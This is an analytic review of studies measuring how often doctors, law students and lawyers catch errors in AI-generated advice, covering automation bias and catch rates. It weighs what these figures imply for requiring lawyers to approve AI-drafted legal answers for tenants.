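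The drop from 92% to 35% rests on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomize which wrong answers would appear to have support. The physicians themselves rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already sure that CORA was wrong might have rated its passages as unsupportive for that reason, and would have kept their own answer anyway.

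Chanda and colleagues also cite research in which people without expertise reported more trust in AI answers that had citations, even when the citations were random. This finding makes it more plausible that citations cause some of the deference. But the research concerns reported trust, and the physicians' decisions could have had other causes.

The legal equivalent is a real case on the right subject that does not settle the question. A New York decision about a landlord's failure to provide heating may seem to support withholding all rent, even if the court only reduced what the tenant owed. A reviewer who opens the link will find a genuine judgment containing the expected terms, and may not check further.

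Lawyers have some advantages over the physicians in this study. They can read the whole judgment and see which court gave it, whereas the physicians saw extracts with some sentences highlighted and the source's name hidden. Lawyers also have long practice in separating what a court decided from what it only discussed. These advantages help only if the lawyer reads the case.

### Harm among wrong outputs and among all outputs

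*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial whose results look much more reassuring. Four senior and four junior pathologists each examined 658 cases, mostly of lung tissue, once with an AI's predictions and once without. The two rounds were four weeks apart and in random order.

The pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, they went from a wrong diagnosis without AI to a right one with it in 9.1%, and from right to wrong in 0.6%. These figures alone could make it seem that automation bias hardly matters.

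However, the AI was wrong in only 120 readings (2.3%). In those readings, the pathologists gave the right diagnosis 26 times and repeated the AI's mistake 93 times. They caught 22% of the AI's errors, while the physicians in dermatology caught 34%.

The two sets of figures are compatible because harm across all outputs depends on how often the AI is wrong. In 12 readings, a pathologist who had been right without AI adopted its wrong diagnosis. Those 12 are 10% of the 120 wrong outputs but only 0.2% of all 5,264:

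harm among all outputs = share of outputs that are wrong × harm among wrong outputs

0.2% ≈ 2.3% × 10%

The AI was right in the other 20 readings that worsened. Some of these may have worsened only because the pathologist read the same slide differently on two occasions.

The share of worsened readings also leaves out most of the AI's mistakes that the pathologists failed to catch. In 81 of the 93 readings in which they repeated the AI's error, they had also been wrong without AI. The AI did not make these readings worse, but the pathologists' review would not have protected the patients from a wrong diagnosis.

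The published counts allow a comparison between the two studies:

| | Chanda and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 92 of 736 (12.5%) | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) |
| Doctor right in the end when the AI was wrong | 31 of 92 (34%) | 26 of 120 (22%) |
| Doctor right alone but wrong after seeing wrong advice | 17 of 48 (35%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Those same losses as a share of all decisions | 2.3% | 0.2% |
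| Doctor wrong in the end when the AI was right | 67 of 644 (10%) | 344 of 5,144 (7%) |

In both studies, when the AI's advice was wrong, doctors who had initially chosen the right answer switched to a wrong one about 35% of the time. As a share of all decisions, these switches were ten times as common in the dermatology study as in the pathology study. This was because CORA, the dermatology system, was wrong more than five times as often as the pathology system, and because the physicians had initially been right in about half of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 28% for the pathologists.

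The figure a regulator needs depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether pathologists should have the AI at all should compare the 9.1% of readings that improved with the 0.6% that worsened, because the alternative is a pathologist without it. On that comparison, the AI is clearly worth having unless the few worsened readings did far more harm than the improved ones did good.

To judge whether a doctor's approval makes the AI's output safe, a regulator needs to know what share of the AI's wrong outputs doctors catch. The share of readings that worsened, 0.6%, is almost no help in estimating this. If the pathologists had accepted all 120 of the AI's mistakes, that share would have risen only to about 1%, and the trial would have looked almost as reassuring.

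A figure calculated across all outputs also applies only to an AI with a similar error rate. When Guo and colleagues tested the same model on consecutive patients, it wrongly predicted spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients whose cancer had not spread there. Their trial with pathologists did not include that task. Reviewers who worked the same way as those pathologists would fail to prevent far more harm on it.

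Supporters of requiring lawyers to approve advice to tenants also need to know the catch rate, because they claim that approval protects tenants from the AI's mistakes. Even a small harm rate can affect many people. At 100,000 answers a month, a rate of 0.2% would mean 200 people harmed.

### Reviewed answers compared with the AI's own

Medical trials usually compare doctors who have AI with doctors who do not. For a client of an online legal service, however, the alternative to a reviewed answer is often the AI's unreviewed answer. The counts from both studies can also be used to compare AI advice with and without review, and on these test cases the doctors added more errors than they removed.

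CORA alone was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, while the physicians' final answers were wrong in 128. The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's errors but were wrong in 67 decisions where CORA was right. In 61 of those 67, they had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the right one. In the pathology trial, the AI was wrong in 120 readings and the pathologists who used it were wrong in 438. None of the eight pathologists matched the AI's accuracy of 97.7%.

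An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, supports the same conclusion. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why GPT-4 did not help the physicians more. They might have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

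Several features of these studies favour the AI. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA had classified its search results as sufficient, fewer than half of the original pool. The questions had fixed answers, and the physicians could not look anything up. Simple counts also don't show whether doctors caught the most dangerous errors.

The doctors also gave their own diagnosis or answer rather than approving a draft, so a doctor who ignored the AI and answered wrongly counted as overruling it. A lawyer reviewing a finished reply can spoil it only by deliberately changing it, and can leave the text alone when unsure. Wrong changes should therefore be rarer in legal review than the 7% to 10% in these studies, but corrections might be rarer too.

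Less experienced doctors gained more from the AI's help and were also misled more by its mistakes. With the AI, accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among the junior pathologists and by 4.4 points among the senior ones, while wrong suggestions misled Dratsch's least experienced radiologists the most. Both results may be because less experienced doctors follow advice more readily, which helped when 2.3% of it was wrong and hurt when 30% was. A legal service that hired junior lawyers to review a very accurate AI might get good results mainly because the lawyers accepted nearly everything.

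The AI also raised agreement among the pathologists from 0.55 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of this increase probably came from more of them being right. But they also tended to repeat the AI's mistakes, so a second pathologist who saw the same prediction would be unlikely to catch many of the errors the first had missed.

### Planted errors, fictional patients and short sessions

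Most of these experiments contained far more bad advice than a usable product would give. The wrong advice made up 30% of suggestions in the main part of Dratsch's experiment, 22% of Biro's drafts, and half of the recommendations for the misled group in Pakistan. By comparison, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which about 7% of AI replies to hypothetical cancer patients risked severe harm or death.

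Frequent errors give reviewers more reason to be suspicious, so the low-prevalence effect suggests that catch rates would be lower in practice. The pathology trial, which had the fewest AI errors and a catch rate of 22%, appears to fit this pattern. But the difficulty of the cases could explain the low catch rate without any loss of attention, because the pathologists had been right without AI in only 28% of the readings where the AI was wrong, compared with 83% overall.

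None of the participants' mistakes could hurt a patient or lead to a malpractice claim, which may have made them less careful. But they knew researchers were studying them, and Chanda's physicians had to assess every cited passage before continuing. They had also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, which gave them something to defend. A lawyer who opens a finished draft usually hasn't committed to an answer beforehand or assessed every cited passage.

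Trials with real patients tend to measure how well doctors and AI perform together. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. These results are good evidence that radiologists and AI can work well together in screening, but they do not show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

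The sessions were also short. Chanda's physicians needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes for all 16 questions, and nobody told them whether CORA's advice had been right. They had little chance to learn where it tended to fail, or to become complacent after months of good answers, whereas a housing lawyer who reviews 7,500 drafts a year could do either.

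## Trials with law students and law professors

Like most of the medical trials, most experiments on AI in legal work compare people with an AI tool to people without one, so they do not show how many of the tool's mistakes a lawyer would catch. Most participants have also been law students, who, unlike lawyers, do not risk losing a licence if they miss a mistake.

### From GPT-4 to legal research tools

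In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4. The model helped significantly on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) then tested GPT-4 assistance on realistic legal tasks. Students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

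Later tools also raised quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared students working without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons through a problem before answering, or with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students completed six assignments. Quality rose by roughly 10% to 28% on four of them with o1-preview, and by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six.

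Schwarcz and colleagues also looked for hallucinations in the students' work. They report that Vincent AI introduced no more than were found in work done without AI, but that o1-preview did. This helps a firm choose between tools, but it doesn't show what share of the hallucinations students caught, because the number left in finished work depends on both how many the tool produced and how many the students removed. If ten finished memos each contain an invented case, the tool may have invented ten cases and the students caught none, or it may have invented 50 and the students caught 40. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to compare each AI draft with the memo the student handed in.

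### The Minnesota trial

In April 2026 four professors at the University of Minnesota Law School published a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a commentary by a consultant who had given feedback on a draft of the paper, describes the four tasks:

- Students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar point of property law and write a memo explaining the rule.
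- They had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources.
- They had up to an hour to write a second memo, applying the rule to a client's situation.
- They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo.

Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first memo. Nobody used AI for the next two tasks, and everybody used it for the revision.

The first task included something like review. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four professors, explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students with Gemini were told to read the sources and check its output against them. Their memos were 50% to 70% better than the other group's, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, but that figure does not measure how many of Gemini's mistakes the students found.

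Students who started with AI wrote better second memos after losing access to it, although the professors had predicted that they would do worse. Schwarcz thinks Gemini had helped them understand the rule, because the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. However, students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group also had better notes. The passage of the paper that Midwest Frontier AI quotes says only that early AI use did not reduce comprehension, as measured by the closed-book questions.

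The result is still mildly encouraging for review, since a lawyer who reads the sources alongside a draft may learn the law while checking it. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in an essay on why legal practice has changed so little that lawyers, especially junior ones, often struggle to understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them. Reading time may explain the difference. The students had 75 minutes and a packet containing everything they needed, whereas a lawyer with 12 minutes for each answer would have little time to study an unfamiliar point.

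In the revision, students with weak memos improved them, but those with strong memos tended to make them modestly worse. Schwarcz offers an explanation but calls it speculation. Tired students in a hurry may have deferred to the AI too much, and Gemini may have made precise sentences vaguer without the students noticing, because they already knew what they had meant.

Chance could account for part of the pattern. A memo with an unusually high mark has often benefited from luck in the marking, so the best memos would tend to score lower the second time even if the revisions had no effect. For the same reason, the worst would tend to score higher. No group revised without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline Gemini caused.

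In the revision task, the person writes and the AI edits, which reverses the usual order of review. Students decided which edits to accept, but the researchers measured the change in the memo's score, not the share of harmful edits that students rejected. The result matters most for a service that lets a model shorten or polish an answer after a lawyer has approved it. If the lawyer wrote "answer within ten days, even if you have already paid", a shorter version might leave out the second half. The lawyer therefore needs to approve the final text.

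### Highlights, summaries and two attorneys who disagreed

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the summary, some saw both, and some had no AI help.

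Highlighting alone cut the time students needed by about 30%, with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and students with both saved less time than those with highlighting alone. A separate analysis of the same participants found that highlighting did not change the share of time they spent on each part of a document. This is reassuring because highlighting could have drawn readers away from important unmarked text.

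The researchers deliberately excluded bad outputs from this experiment, using only complaints for which two expert attorneys had both rated the AI's summary ready to publish. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well people review AI output.

Whether a summary passed review depended heavily on which attorney read it. Both attorneys approved 58 of the 100 one-sentence summaries, and at least one approved 91, so they disagreed about 33. They agreed on the other 67, compared with about 62 if each had approved about three-quarters of the summaries at random. The ratings covered quality as well as accuracy, so many of the disagreements may have been about style.

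Nielsen and colleagues also describe a 2021 test that comes closer to human-in-the-loop review. Two legally trained employees of a commercial legal service checked AI summaries against the original complaints. With the same kind of highlighting, their average time fell from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, and they said in interviews that they trusted the summaries more. The researchers did not score the quality of the checking, so the employees may have found errors faster, or may have looked less carefully because they trusted the AI more.

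### Confident wrong answers in India

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three AI systems and separately surveyed 380 Indian law students. The students never saw the systems' answers, so the study cannot show whether students know when AI is wrong, which is the question in its subtitle.

In the AI test, John and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI 60 contract law cases and asked each system to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT got 53 right, Perplexity 46 and Meta AI 41. All three did worst on cases about a 2018 change in the law. In one of these, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, but the statute requires 30 days' notice.

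Of the 40 wrong answers, 32 came with a confidence rating of 9 or 10, including all 19 of Meta AI's. A lawyer who checked only the answers rated below 9 would have missed those 32. John and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have inflated the ratings by telling each system to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. At least one case concerned an unsettled point on which the researchers wanted the systems to express uncertainty, even though the instructions asked for a definitive verdict.

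In the survey, 79% of the students said they had come across a case invented by an AI system. More than half said they verified AI output only "sometimes". Students who had come across several invented cases rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after a bad experience. It is just as plausible that checking leads students to discover more invented cases, since those who never look up citations may not know they have seen any.

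The researchers surveyed whichever students were available about their own habits and reported averages without testing other explanations. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how often students check, and it doesn't show how well they check.

### The Stanford comparison

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led working paper, compared AI with contract law professors. Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools wrote questions of the kind first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, divided equally among cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical situations and policy. Each professor then answered ten questions written by the others.

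Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. NotebookLM, a Google tool, could search the professors' casebook. The researchers told both systems to write answers about as long as the professors'. They then showed the professors pairs of answers without saying who or what had written them. Some pairs contained two AI answers. In each of 2,918 comparisons, a professor chose the answer they would rather give a student, and could flag either one as harmful to learning.

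When the judges compared an AI answer with a professor's, they chose the AI's about 75% of the time. Each of the 16 judges chose the AI's answer in at least 56% of these pairs. The AI's advantage was about as large on hypothetical situations, which require applying the law to new facts, as on recalling cases and statutes. On average, the judges flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers.

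The professors were at a disadvantage because they were told to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. Judging a pair of answers took only about 45 seconds in the researchers' trial runs. Longer answers won more often, but length and other features of style did not fully explain the AI's advantage.

Professors flagged an answer when they thought it would hinder a student's learning, so the harm figures are also not error rates. An answer could be flagged because it was confusing rather than wrong, and the researchers did not compare the flags with an answer key. A low rate could mean that the AI made few serious mistakes, or that its mistakes were harder to notice in 45 seconds.

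### What the comparison implies for review

A rule that requires a lawyer's approval is based on the assumption that the lawyer can improve the draft. The Stanford results are evidence against trying to do this by replacing the AI's answer with a quick one from memory. If the flags were a fair measure of errors, a reviewer who corrected 60% of the AI's wrong answers would reduce errors overall only if they made fewer than 2.2% of its right answers wrong. A professor whose own quick answers are flagged 12% of the time might not meet that standard if they rewrote drafts freely.

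The averages also hide large differences between professors. The judges flagged one professor's answers only 1% of the time and another's almost 40%. Each professor wrote only about ten answers, so luck probably exaggerates the gap. Both would still satisfy a rule that requires only a qualified reviewer, since they teach contract law at American law schools.

Professors whose own answers won more often were not noticeably better at recognising colleagues' strong answers. With 16 judges, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship between the two skills. Still, the result gives a legal service some reason to test how well lawyers review answers instead of hiring the best writers.

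Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges shared a professional standard, because they agreed more often than a general preference for AI would require. This benchmark is lenient, because it is the lowest level of agreement possible given how often AI won. On hypothetical situations, the questions most like a client's, the judges chose Gemini's answer over a professor's about 74% of the time. Judges who chose Gemini at that rate independently, without regard to the particular answers, would agree about 62% of the time. The actual judges agreed about 65% of the time, so two experts disagreed about which answer was better roughly a third of the time. Agreement was higher on policy questions, at about 77%.

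These findings do not show that lawyers should not read AI drafts. The professors compared finished answers and never had to correct one, so the study did not measure how often they would catch errors or make wrong changes. People can often recognise a good answer that they would not have written, and the professors' consistent choice of AI answers suggests that experts might leave good drafts alone. However, the professors did not know which answers came from AI. A lawyer who knows that AI wrote a draft, and will be responsible for it, might rewrite more of it or look up more of its claims.

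The questions also left out much of what a lawyer does for a client. In one, someone offers to sell a poster for $20 but says the buyer can accept only by having "Contracts Are Cool" written in the sky over the city. The buyer accepts by telegram instead, and the student asks whether there is a contract. The question includes all the facts needed to answer it, but a real buyer might forget to mention that the seller had replied to the telegram, or might already have missed the deadline for suing.

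Only two of the 40 questions were labeled as containing a false premise, such as a tenant's belief that paying part of the rent stops an eviction. The task involved no court procedure to follow and no client to question. The professors' casebook also covered most of the material, whereas the answer to a tenant may depend on a local rule that changed last month. The comparison therefore gives little information about errors of omission caused by a client leaving something out.

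Sarath Sanga, a Yale co-author of the study, said in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) that AI had met the standard lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments. The study supports this for short explanations to first-year students. Lawyers also judge one another on whether they asked the right questions and met the deadline, which the study did not test.

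The professors judged the comparison in August 2025, and the AI in it was already old by the time the paper appeared. Salinas and colleagues later used another AI model to rank newer systems, after finding that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. Every system ranked above the professors on average, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. If that pattern holds for legal advice, a reviewer working from memory can now add even less, and more of the reviewer's value comes from talking to the client and checking sources.

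### Practising lawyers

Evidence from practising lawyers is scarcer. Nielsen and colleagues cite a 2024 field study in which legal professionals with access to a language model reported being more productive, but the study relied on the participants' own estimates.

JudgmentBench, described in *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, is closer to a test of human review. Practising attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. They ranked the levels almost perfectly when comparing two answers side by side, but when they scored answers against a list of criteria, their scores barely reflected the levels and they agreed with one another only moderately.

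A lawyer who approves drafts for an online service normally sees one answer at a time, as the attorneys did when scoring, and so may find it hard to tell that a draft is mediocre without a better one beside it. But the test concerned overall quality, not whether a lawyer would notice a single wrong deadline in an otherwise excellent answer. The researchers created the quality levels by changing the instructions to an AI model, which made the weaker answers worse in every respect at once.

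A limited search found no trial that measured how many planted errors practising lawyers catch in AI-written legal drafts. Such a trial may exist, but without it the 60% catch rate in the examples above is only an assumption. The closest measured figures are from medicine, where doctors caught about a fifth to a third of AI errors in the trials that allow a count.

A first trial in law could be small, with 20 lawyers each reviewing 40 drafts, five of which contain a planted error. The lawyers would have 100 chances in total to catch an error, enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 30%, but not from one of 55%. One draft in eight would contain an error, probably a higher share than in real use, so the result might overstate the lawyers' normal catch rate. At $60 a review, their time would cost $48,000, about a quarter of what a service with 100,000 requests a month would spend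 on review each day.

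## What happens where review is already in use

In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance which AI outputs are wrong. Researchers have to judge each output afterwards from the records, so their error counts are less certain than those from a trial with an answer key. But the professionals they observe have real patients or cases, ordinary time pressure and no reason to think that someone is testing them.

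### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied AI advice at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, all run by the private social enterprise Penda Health. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who are not physicians but may diagnose and prescribe independently. After writing notes on a patient, clinicians could click a button to send them, with identifying details removed, to GPT-4o and receive comments on diagnosis, tests and treatment. They could then revise the notes or leave them unchanged.

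Clinicians used the tool in almost half of all consultations between July and September 2024. The researchers sampled 1,469 consultations, and a panel of Kenyan physicians compared the clinician's first notes, the AI's comments and the final record from each.

The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), rating 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. If partial adoption counts as a miss, clinicians caught the harmful advice in 42% of cases. A check of follow-up records found no patients harmed as a result.

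The panel also had safety concerns about the clinicians' own first notes in 547 consultations (37%), most often because the clinician had chosen an inappropriate medicine or had not considered a serious diagnosis. After the AI's comments, clinicians removed the risk fully in 67 of these cases and partly in another 51. This split comes from the paper's detailed results, although its abstract lists all 118 cases as fully resolved.

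Agweyu and colleagues call the adoption asymmetric because clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 22% is 118 of the 547 consultations with a safety concern. It rises to about 25% if we count only those in which the panel judged that the AI had given helpful guidance. Even so, the AI's comments reduced a risk in more cases (118) than they put harmful advice into the record (67), because good advice was much more common than bad. Whether patients were better off overall depends on how serious each case was, which these totals do not measure.

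Inertia could explain much of the asymmetry, even if bad advice is no more persuasive than good advice. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of consultations. When the researchers re-examined the major safety concerns, they found that most were failures by the AI to object, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A mistake like that stays in the record if the clinician does nothing, whereas a useful warning makes a difference only if the clinician acts on it.

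Some of the inertia may have come from experience with the tool. In a separate study, the same clinicians said they lost confidence in it when its answers did not fit local conditions, such as when it suggested an unavailable drug. A lawyer who has seen an AI cite another state's eviction rules might likewise dismiss its next warning, even if the warning is correct.

The counts are rough. A single physician judged most of the records, and one member of the panel raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Many of the 37 proved to be matters of judgement when re-examined. The panel also found that 99% of the AI's responses agreed with local clinical guidelines, so a clinic that measured only this agreement would have missed almost all of the harmful advice.

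These clinicians are in much the same position as an attorney who drafts an answer to an eviction petition and then asks an AI to comment on it. A lawyer at the online service the tenant uses starts from the AI's text instead. If that lawyer is just as reluctant to change the existing text, the tenant will receive nearly all of the AI's correct advice and nearly all of its errors.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

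In Biro's simulation, at least a third of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. But doctors in real clinics have mostly ignored the drafts and written their own replies.

One of the first pilots took place at Stanford in the summer of 2023. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians who could start each reply from a GPT-4 draft or from a blank page. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts. Primary care pharmacists used 44%, while the physicians and advanced practitioners in the same clinics used 15%. Across all messages, the share used was about 14%, because clinicians with more messages tended to use a smaller share of the drafts.

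The drafts did not save measurable time. Computer logs showed that reading and answering a message took an average of 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in San Diego that had a stronger design because it included a comparison group. The researchers gave 52 volunteer doctors access to the drafts, starting at one of two randomly assigned times, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had no access. With drafts, doctors spent about 22% more time reading before they began a reply, and their replies were 18% longer. Their writing time did not change significantly.

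An example from San Diego shows how review added work when a doctor had to read a draft to find out that most of it was unusable. A patient had written about a sore elbow, and the draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept the opening pleasantry and replaced the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that an examination should come first.

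Each reply also carried a default statement that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" it. The wording was the same however much the doctor had changed, so a patient could not tell from it whether the doctor had revised the reply carefully or only glanced at it.

Later studies have not changed this picture much. Hu and colleagues found seven studies of live use, all with GPT-4, and report that average use in the pilots was no higher than 20%. One of the seven recorded 35.8% in a follow-up after nurses had joined, but staff in that study used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published from 2023 to 2025 and describes low adoption, a "near-universal need for clinician edits" and inconsistent time savings.

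Neither the Stanford nor the San Diego pilot counted how many drafts were wrong or how many wrong ones reached patients, so it is unclear whether heavy editing meant that clinicians were catching errors. A doctor may reject a draft because it is dangerous or too long, or may reject it without reading it. San Diego's doctors typically spent about half a minute reading before they started a reply, and that time had to cover both the patient's message and the draft.

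AI drafts may save more time in law than they did for doctors. A typical San Diego reply took a doctor about a minute to write, so even a perfect draft could save little. A lawyer who needs an hour to answer a tenant from scratch has far more to gain. But the pilots give reason not to assume that review always takes a small fraction of the writing time, as the 12-minute check did in the earlier example. Most of the evidence from live use predates newer models, whose drafts may need less work.

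### What human checking did for dictated notes

The most encouraging figure for human review in this literature comes from dictation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and medicine, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. At first glance, this suggests that doctors caught nearly nine in ten errors.

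*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors in Boston and Colorado dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared it with the note at each stage. They reported the percentage of notes with at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care.

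| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The doctors' review, which is the step that resembles a lawyer approving a draft, left 21 of the remaining 41 in place. The doctors reduced errors in general by only 29%, so they may have concentrated on the ones that mattered most.

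Transcriptionists are professional editors who normally listen to the recording as they work, so they can check the text against an independent source. The doctors had to rely largely on memory, and they took almost a day or longer to sign half of the notes. Both groups missed an error in a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid. The doctor had prescribed it every four hours as needed, but the signed note left out "as needed".

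These results have little bearing on legal advice, but they may apply to work based on a recording, such as a transcript of a client interview. Someone without a law degree could check the transcript against the audio, probably more thoroughly than a busy lawyer would.

The results may not apply to current medical notes. Newer tools summarise a whole consultation, so they determine what is left out. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which such a summary omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript and invented 1.47% of those in the note. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The reviewers also found that studies reported time savings more consistently when their researchers had declared financial ties to the product.

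### A chatbot that questions the patient first

AI may save professionals more time when it collects facts before a conversation than when it drafts text for them to check. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two groups of patients answered a chatbot's questions for about three and a half minutes before they saw the doctor, one with staff help and one without. The chatbot then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. A third group did not use the chatbot.

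Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Their consultations lasted 3.1 minutes with patients who had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.4 minutes with those who had not used it. Including the reading time, doctors saved about a minute per patient.

Fifteen seconds leaves little time to question a diagnosis, so Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were copying from the AI's reports. They tested whether a statistical classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had seen a report from those of doctors who had not, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in how the two groups wrote about history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call these results "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content.

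That conclusion is too strong. If the chatbot was usually right, notes based on its report would look much like notes based on the doctor's own assessment. In the cases the researchers compared, the doctor's diagnosis agreed with the chatbot's in 67% and openly disagreed in fewer than 6%. In most of the others, the doctor had left the diagnosis blank. A few copied mistakes would hardly show up in this comparison, and the researchers did not count how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

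The trial gives some reassurance that the reports did not change doctors' decisions wholesale. Each specialist also went on to speak to the patient, who could correct the report. A housing lawyer could work the same way, speaking briefly with the tenant after an AI had asked them about the papers, the lease and any deadline.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The closest legal example of high-volume review is court review of default judgments in debt cases, which began without AI. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the company suing can ask the court for a default judgment, which it can use to take part of the person's wages. Before granting it, the court is supposed to check that the company has proved what the law requires. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well the Superior Court of Los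 Angeles checks requests from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them.

The court's staff handle up to 30,000 such requests a year. The researchers estimate that staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. The researchers had law students apply a detailed checklist to 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, with three students checking each case separately. The students found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In 10%, the company had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before the court ruled.

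The court had approved all 188 cases, so they cannot by themselves show how many bad requests it caught. About half came from a random sample of requests, which gives a better idea. The court rejected none of the requests in that sample on the grounds the researchers studied, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

Lack of time is a more plausible explanation than rare errors, since nearly a third of cases contained something to correct. The student auditors averaged 14 minutes per case. Giving staff attorneys the same time would add about 5,000 hours a year, the work of three or four people. The students also had an explicit checklist, which the court does not ordinarily give its reviewers.

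Worledge and colleagues then tested an assistant built on a language model. The assistant stated whether the files met each requirement and gave a short explanation with quotations that the user could open in the original document. Sixty-six other law students trained for 80 minutes and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Some had the assistant and others worked alone.

With the assistant, students were right on about 5 percentage points more of the requirements and took 26% less time over each. Results for the most serious defects were as follows:

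| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a case that should fail | 73% | 82% |
| Accepted a case with no such defect | 82% | 91% |
| Noticed that the amount requested was too high | 61% | 94% |
| Accepted an amount that was correct | 93% | 91% |

The first row is based on only 11 reviews, so the improvement is just one more correct rejection. The second row matters at least as much. Students working alone wrongly rejected about 35 of the 193 cases without a serious defect, and with the assistant they wrongly rejected about half as many.

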